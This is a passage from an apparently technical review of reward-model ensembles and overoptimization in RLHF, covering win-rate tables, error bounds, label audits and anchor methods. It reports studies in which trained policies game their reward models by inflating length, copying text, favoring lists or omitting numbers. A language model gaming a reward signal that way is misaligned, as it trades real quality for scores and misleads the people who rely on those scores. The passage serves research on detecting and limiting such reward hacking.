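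The reward models disagreed more as optimization increased. When scoring 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different summaries 74 percent of the time. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

### Pretraining seeds compared with fine-tuning seeds

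Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own. The table gives win rates for best-of-64 on TL;DR and best-of-32 on Helpfulness, with each ensemble choosing responses by its members' mean score. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

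| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The pretraining ensemble did best in every row. On TL;DR, its gain over a single model was more than twice the fine-tuning ensemble's. Model size also mattered, as a single model with 3 billion parameters did about as well there as five models with different pretraining and 770 million parameters each.

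The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less than the choice of models. For the largest pretraining ensemble on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3 percent using the lowest score to 90.0 percent using the mean. Even the lowest of these win rates was higher than the best fine-tuning ensemble's.

The T5 evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues had another language model, PaLM 2, compare the responses for the largest reward models. Single reward models were again significantly worse on both tasks. The pretraining ensemble's lead over the fine-tuning ensemble was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. PaLM 2's comparisons also showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's did, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the ensembles' errors.

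Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n does, and the differences between ensembles were larger with it. These are the T5 evaluator's average Helpfulness scores for policies trained against the smallest reward models, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' rewards.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
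| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three do about equally well. At a penalty of 0.05, the single model already overoptimizes while the pretraining ensemble still improves. At 0.025, all three are past their peak, but the pretraining ensemble has lost much less quality. Varying the pretraining therefore allowed more optimization before quality fell, but it didn't prevent the decline.

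### Errors that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the policies acquired during reinforcement learning. They identified five that pretraining ensembles didn't prevent:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length.
- TL;DR summaries also copied more from the post, and the longest copied passage doubled.
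- On XSum/NLI, summaries became very short.
- XSum/NLI summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The preference data explain some of these habits better than others. In TL;DR, people slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more from the post, and optimization exaggerated both preferences. Short, vague summaries suit XSum/NLI because they claim little and so are unlikely to contradict the document. But in the Helpfulness data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple preference for lists in the labels can't explain why the reward models favored them.

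The list habit wasn't quite unanimous either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy against each of the five ensemble members, three of the policies wrote lists about half the time. The policy trained against the mean score also picked up the habit. Taking the lowest score instead might have limited it, but this comparison used only the mean.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but poorly for responses far from the training data. Optimization can push the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The members then agree, so neither the median nor a variance penalty lowers the score.

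This conclusion is less optimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, and I think the main reason is the use of human labels. In the earlier experiment, random label flips gave the ensemble members different errors, which could be averaged out. Human preference data also contain real tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every member can learn and exaggerate.

### Cheaper ensembles and more labels

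These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards. Much of the later work tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers, ensembles that give each member a small set of extra weights, and a method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which separate sets of extra weights protected better against reward hacking than separate output layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the extra-weight and weight-averaging methods vary only the fine-tuning, so they would probably keep any error that comes from the shared pretraining.

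Another approach is to train on more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 labeled pairs. They prove that, in a simplified model of the problem, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of labeled pairs, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit, so the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

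In the experiments, the best gold score under best-of-n rose roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of pairs. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 pairs raises √(ln M) by only 11 percent. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit about as well, but it also grows slowly. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues randomly changed 34 percent of the labels.

Adding more pseudo-labels from a peer would therefore bring slowly diminishing returns even if the labeling errors were random. The theorem doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern.

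### What a very large ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes what happens as an ensemble grows. It considers the policy that best balances the reward r against a KL penalty with coefficient λ. This policy gives each response y a weight equal to its starting probability times e^(r(y)/λ), so overrating a response by N points multiplies its weight by e^(N/λ). For a one-point error, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and rises to 55 when the penalty is weakened to λ = 0.25.

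One theorem on ensembles assumes that n reward models come independently from the same training process and that the policy is trained on their mean score. Let r̄ be the average score over all the models this process could produce. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This limit is the best possible result if r̄ equals true quality, but if r̄ is biased, adding more models brings the policy closer to one that optimizes the bias.

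Which errors remain in r̄ depends on what varies between the models. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, r̄ keeps the errors of the pretrained model they share. If the pretraining seed varies too, those errors can average out, which is consistent with the better results of pretraining ensembles. Errors from the preference data or from web text in general remain in both cases.

The 1/√n rate may also be less helpful than it sounds, because in the worst case its constant grows like e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible score. With B = 2 and λ = 0.5, that is about 6,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested other parts of their theory but ran no experiments with ensembles.

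### How much a search can inflate the score

Afrin and Shihab study ensembles of a fixed size under best-of-K sampling. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error, which the previous section calculated from the number of models and their error correlation. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, then for any positive t, the expected largest error among K responses is at most

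(ln K)/t + tv/2

The first term falls as t increases and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the bound

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

The overstatement is the chosen response's average score minus its true quality, ignoring any constant that the models add to the scores of all responses to the prompt. The expected loss in quality from choosing this response instead of the truly best one is at most twice this bound.

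The bound grows slowly with the number of samples, rising by 41 percent from 16 samples to 256. If the effective number of models is m, then v is 1/m of a single model's error variance, so searching K^m responses with the ensemble has the same bound as searching K with one model. Four models with an error correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.6, so searching 84 responses with them has the same bound as searching 16 with one model. For the same bound, the 84 would rise to 256 with an unlimited number of models at the same correlation, and to 65,536 with four independent models.

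The bound applies to candidates from a fixed policy. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but the extension holds only if the errors stay within the same limits at every step, whatever the search has found so far. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy toward responses where every reward model's errors are larger.

### Five judges on math problems

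Afrin and Shihab then tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose known answers give an exact measure of quality. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. About 3 percent of its solutions were correct, but a perfect judge could have picked a correct one for 36.7 percent of the problems.

Selecting by the mean of all five scores gave a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than selecting by a single judge's score did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging reduced score inflation more clearly, by 0.107 on the judges' calibrated scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

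No other rule clearly beat the mean. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the judges by their error covariances each reached 10.8 percent, one more problem out of 120 than the mean. The judge that had looked best on separate data reached 7.5 percent. With so few problems and such a weak policy, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

The four-model audit described in the previous section showed a similar contrast. Using four judges instead of one reduced how much the top score among 32 responses overstated quality by 33 percent for one policy and 46 percent for another, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10 and 16 percent. Averaging the judges' scores can make the top score more realistic without changing which response is selected.

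### Which policy should write the pairs for cross-labeling?

All these studies combine scores, and none of them trains reward models on each other's labels, so what they imply for cross-labeling is an inference. The formula for random error gives one way to work it out. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high score raises each part in proportion to its variance. The table shows how a 2-point gain in the score that the policy trains on splits among the parts.

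| The policy trains on | True quality | Shared error | Models' own errors | Shared part of the inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Mean of two | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Mean of five | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 83% |
| Mean of very many | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, a peer that took no part in the selection would measure a gain of 1.5 points, or 75 percent of the total. That is close to the 76 percent that Eisenstein and colleagues found for models with different pretraining. The peer's labels could help correct the 0.5 points of inflation from the first model's own error, but not the 0.5 points from error the two models share.

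Optimizing against a larger ensemble produces better responses, but the models share a larger fraction of the inflation that remains. If the same models then label pairs of these responses for each other, they have fewer individual mistakes to correct. A variance penalty should have a similar effect. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, it kept disagreement almost at its starting level, so the models would be able to correct little in each other's labels of the policy's responses.

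Cross-labeling should therefore work best on pairs from a policy that trained against only one of the models, with the others supplying the labels. Optimization makes that model's own errors more common in the pairs, and the other models are likely to disagree with it on those errors. But it also makes the errors that all the models share more common. If every model favors a list over a better paragraph, the other models' labels would agree, pass a confidence threshold and strengthen the preference for lists. A policy trained against the updated models would then write even more lists.

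New labels from outside the group would work differently. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and retraining the reward model on new human labels in each round, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. The gain comes from the β term, which they attribute mostly to responses outside the training data. The shortfall from random error stays the same. Peer reward models are better suited to reducing random error. Their labels would produce the same gain as human labels only if they ranked the new responses correctly.

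Choosing pairs by disagreement might make better use of peers, but the evidence is limited. Afrin and Shihab used direct preference optimization to train policies on model-labeled pairs from the prompts where their judges disagreed most. They ran only three training seeds, too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

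## What labels from outside the group add

An anchor, meaning a label from outside the group, can reveal an error that all the models share, which the models' own scores cannot. An anchor can sometimes be wrong, as long as its errors are unrelated to the group's. Labels from humans, exact checkers and held-out judges meet this condition to different degrees.

### How independent is each kind of anchor?

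Reward models learn from human labels, so new labels from the same people under the same conditions can repeat the models' mistakes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, which had led labelers to prefer copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. More labels from the same hurried people would have favored the same copying. Labels from people with more time, or from experts who had no part in the training data, are a better check.

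An exact checker compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program on tests, so a response's length or tone can't influence it. But it measures only correctness, and it is useless when every response gets the same result. Afrin and Shihab had this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the HumanEval programming tasks, where none of its programs passed the tests. On grade-school math problems, about 37 percent of the policy's solutions were correct, so the checker separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

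A held-out judge is a model that the developer keeps out of the group. It takes little compute and can score any response, but it has probably learned from much of the same text as the models it checks. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges, reward models built on Llama and Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on the math problems. When the policy had found at least one correct solution, the judges ranked a correct one first 73 and 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the ensemble under test. The correlation was −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so when one judge ranked a response high, the other tended to rank it low. At least one of them must measure quality poorly on those prompts, and no checker exists to show which.

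### Auditing the pairs on which the models agree

In the earlier example, two reward models share a cause of error, and 13 percent of the labels they agree on are wrong. A developer could draw 200 of the agreed pairs at random and have people relabel them without seeing the models' choices. If the human labels are right, they should differ from the models' labels on about 26 pairs. With 26 differences, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from 9 to 18 percent.

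If errors were independent, only about 10 of the 200 pairs (5 percent) would be wrong, and fewer than one audit in 10,000 would find 26 or more. So 200 labels are enough to detect the shared error, but narrowing the estimate to within two percentage points would take about 1,100.

The 26 pairs can also help people identify the common cause, which accounts for about 24 of them in this example. If that cause is length, the models will have chosen the longer response in nearly all of those, and people can then check other agreed pairs that fit the pattern.

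An audit of disputed pairs would not reveal this, because exactly one of the two models is wrong on each disputed pair, however often both are wrong on the pairs where they agree. The table compares the example with two models that disagree equally often but whose errors have no common cause.

| | Common cause | No common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the models disagree | 16.2% | 16.2% |
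| Each model's error rate | 19% | 9% |
| Each model's mistakes in 200 disputed pairs | about 100 | about 100 |
| Wrong labels in 200 agreed pairs | about 26 | about 2 |

The audit is only as good as its labels. If people mislabel a share h of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the models', then

models' error rate = (share of labels contradicted − h) / (1 − 2h)

Suppose each labeler is wrong on 11 percent of pairs, the rate estimated earlier from how often skilled labelers disagree. If one person labels each pair and 26 labels contradict the model, the model's estimated error rate is only 2.6 percent, because human mistakes explain most of the contradictions. A majority vote of three independent labelers is wrong on 3.4 percent of pairs. With the same 26 contradictions, the estimate rises to about 10 percent, with an interval from 6 to 16 percent, all of it above the 5 percent expected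 from independent errors.

Such corrections don't help if people share the models' bias. Labelers who repeated half of the models' mistakes would contradict the models on only 13 pairs. An audit can also miss rare errors, since finding no mistakes in 200 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues propose relabeling 5 percent of the training data to estimate noise, which could also serve as an audit if people label randomly chosen pairs.

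### Should people label the pairs on which models disagree?

In the example, labeling 100 disputed pairs reveals 100 mistakes, one per pair. Labeling 100 agreed pairs reveals 13 pairs that both models misrank, or 26 mistakes. Choosing pairs by disagreement therefore looks like an efficient way to correct mistakes that only one model makes, but it never finds the mistakes both models share.

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested whether reward models become more accurate when humans label the pairs of Reddit post summaries the models disagree on most, rather than random pairs. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label only for the pair on which the models' predicted probabilities varied most. After 4,096 labels, this method had produced no significant gain in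 accuracy over random choice.

Choosing the pairs with probabilities closest to 50 percent didn't help either, even though *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* found that such pairs contain more errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that people's choices on these pairs are close to random, so the model learns little from each label.

To measure how well disagreement predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement on a pair and its error was 0.25 with 3 models and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They attribute the low correlation to models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model being too alike, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results on pretraining seeds. They also note that a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in an earlier study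 of simulated robots and Atari games.

Two recent papers also found no consistent gain from selecting pairs to label over choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in implied reward. The tests used policies of up to 7 billion parameters and labels from AI judges, including GPT-5. The method did not consistently raise win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random choice. However, the weakest policy, Gemma-2B, lost about 10 points of general benchmark accuracy on average with random pairs and almost none with selected ones. This evidence is indirect, because the method doesn't use disagreement between reward models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers control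 tasks, no method did better with selected pairs than with random ones when the labels came from crowd workers.

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which attaches 100 small output networks to one 9-billion-parameter reward model. A fixed random network added to each output network helps keep the 100 predictions different. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the method requests a label for the pair, out of 120 possible, on which the predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000.

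Disagreement accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, because the method also updates the policy and reward model continually as labels arrive. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both changes. Their result may differ from the 2022 one partly because they choose among newly written responses. Gleave and Irving had warned that choosing from a fixed pool could understate the benefit.

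The labels in the DeepMind experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final policies. The evaluation would therefore treat any bias in that model as quality, so the experiment can't show whether the method would save as many human labels. The 100 output networks also take the same internal features as input. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a similar design in which the shared part of the model never changes during training, so the networks can differ only in how they use its features.

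A criterion other than disagreement may also work better for selecting pairs to label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, which measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the reward model's final-layer weights. They favor pairs that cover varied kinds of responses and have moderate score differences, and report better results than with other selection methods.

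The 2022 result therefore isn't a general rule, but choosing pairs by disagreement has yet to show a clear benefit with human labels on language tasks. None of these experiments tests whether choosing pairs this way finds errors the models share. A developer who sends disputed pairs to people should still have them label a random sample of the pairs the models agree on.

### One noisy anchor and two

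Noise in an anchor's scores looks like an error that all the models share, as it did with the stand-in for true quality in Afrin and Shihab's four-model estimate. Let eⱼ be model j's error and η the anchor's error. A developer who subtracts the anchor's score from the model's observes eⱼ − η. If η is unrelated to the models' errors and has variance τ², the measured covariance between two models' errors is

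Cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + τ²

The models' disagreement gives no warning of the extra τ², because η cancels out of the difference between two models' scores.

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂, and measure one model against each:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ)

This holds if the two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab checked it in a simulation of four models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5. The true variance of the average error was 0.625.

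| Variance of each anchor's error | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Without independence, the second equation gains three terms:

− Cov(eⱼ, η₂) − Cov(eₖ, η₁) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

Suppose the models and both anchors all have the same length bias, with variance b. The true covariance then includes b, the first two extra terms together subtract 2b, and the last adds b back, so the bias cancels out of the estimate, as it does with a single anchor that shares it.

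Afrin and Shihab confirmed the correction only in simulation. Their two judges' scores had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which is a reason not to use those judges for it. If both judges measured the same quality, with errors unrelated to each other and to quality, the covariance of their scores would equal the variance of quality, which can't be negative. Afrin and Shihab consider an exact checker and a held-out judge a more credible combination, but if the checker is exact, its error is zero and the second judge is unnecessary.

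### A guarantee that needs 100,000 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also use two anchors to build a certificate, a guarantee about how much quality a best-of-K search can lose because of the ensemble's errors. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each of m prompts, sample two responses and subtract the anchor's score from the ensemble's score for each.
2. Take the difference between the two results, which removes any constant that the ensemble adds to all responses to that prompt. Doing this with both anchors gives Δ₁ and Δ₂.
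3. Estimate the variance of the ensemble's error as half the average of Δ₁Δ₂.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, C₁C₂√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)), where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible sizes of Δ₁ and Δ₂, and δ is the accepted chance that the variance exceeds the result.

They applied this to the math problems with 80 pairs of responses, using the exact checker and a Llama reward model as anchors. With C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, the margin was 0.61, while the median variance estimate was only 0.017. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because in all 855 combinations of models, scoring rules and search sizes it guaranteed only that the loss in quality would be at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

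Shrinking the margin to 0.017 takes 16 × 3.69 / (2 × 0.017²), or about 100,000 pairs. An exact checker could easily score that many, but people could not. The audit of pairs on which the models agree needs far fewer labels because it only estimates how often the models are wrong on ordinary pairs. The certificate needs more because it has to cover the highest-scoring of many responses, and its margin depends on the largest possible differences rather than the actual ones.

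### CARE and the assumptions that replace an anchor

Another approach is to assume enough about the judges' errors to separate quality from bias using their scores alone. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each score as the result of true quality and a few hidden common causes, such as a bias toward long answers.

CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part, which describes direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which describes hidden causes that affect many judges. It treats the strongest hidden cause as quality and weights the judges by how strongly that cause affects them. CARE-Tensor, designed for preferences and other discrete judgments, divides the judges into three groups. It uses products of scores across the groups to estimate how the judges respond to each combination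 of quality and bias.

By default, both versions assume that quality causes more of the shared variation than any bias does. CARE-SVD also assumes that quality and the biases affect the judges in nearly orthogonal patterns. CARE-Tensor needs the three groups to be independent once quality and the hidden bias are known, a form of the conditional independence that co-training requires.

Suppose ten judges are all equally sensitive to quality and all equally sensitive to length. Quality and length then each move all ten scores together, so their effects form a single pattern that CARE-SVD can't separate. The method can remove a bias only if it affects some judges more than others.

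Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 language models as judges, each with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives percent accuracy on preference pairs. "Best other method" is the best of seven alternatives, including majority voting and plain averaging.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
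| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the best alternative on four of the five datasets, by up to 9.6 points. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of them. In another test, adding a fake citation to a response moved CARE-SVD's combined score by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale and the plain average by 0.33, so the method can reduce at least some known biases.

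These results still depended on outside labels. Zhao and colleagues chose CARE's settings by its accuracy on a labeled 15 percent of the data, or 750 examples in a dataset of 5,000. In Afrin and Shihab's small test of five reward models on math problems, CARE-SVD selected a correct solution for 11 of the 120 problems, one fewer than the plain mean did. For cases where a bias might influence the scores more than quality does, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which hidden cause is quality.
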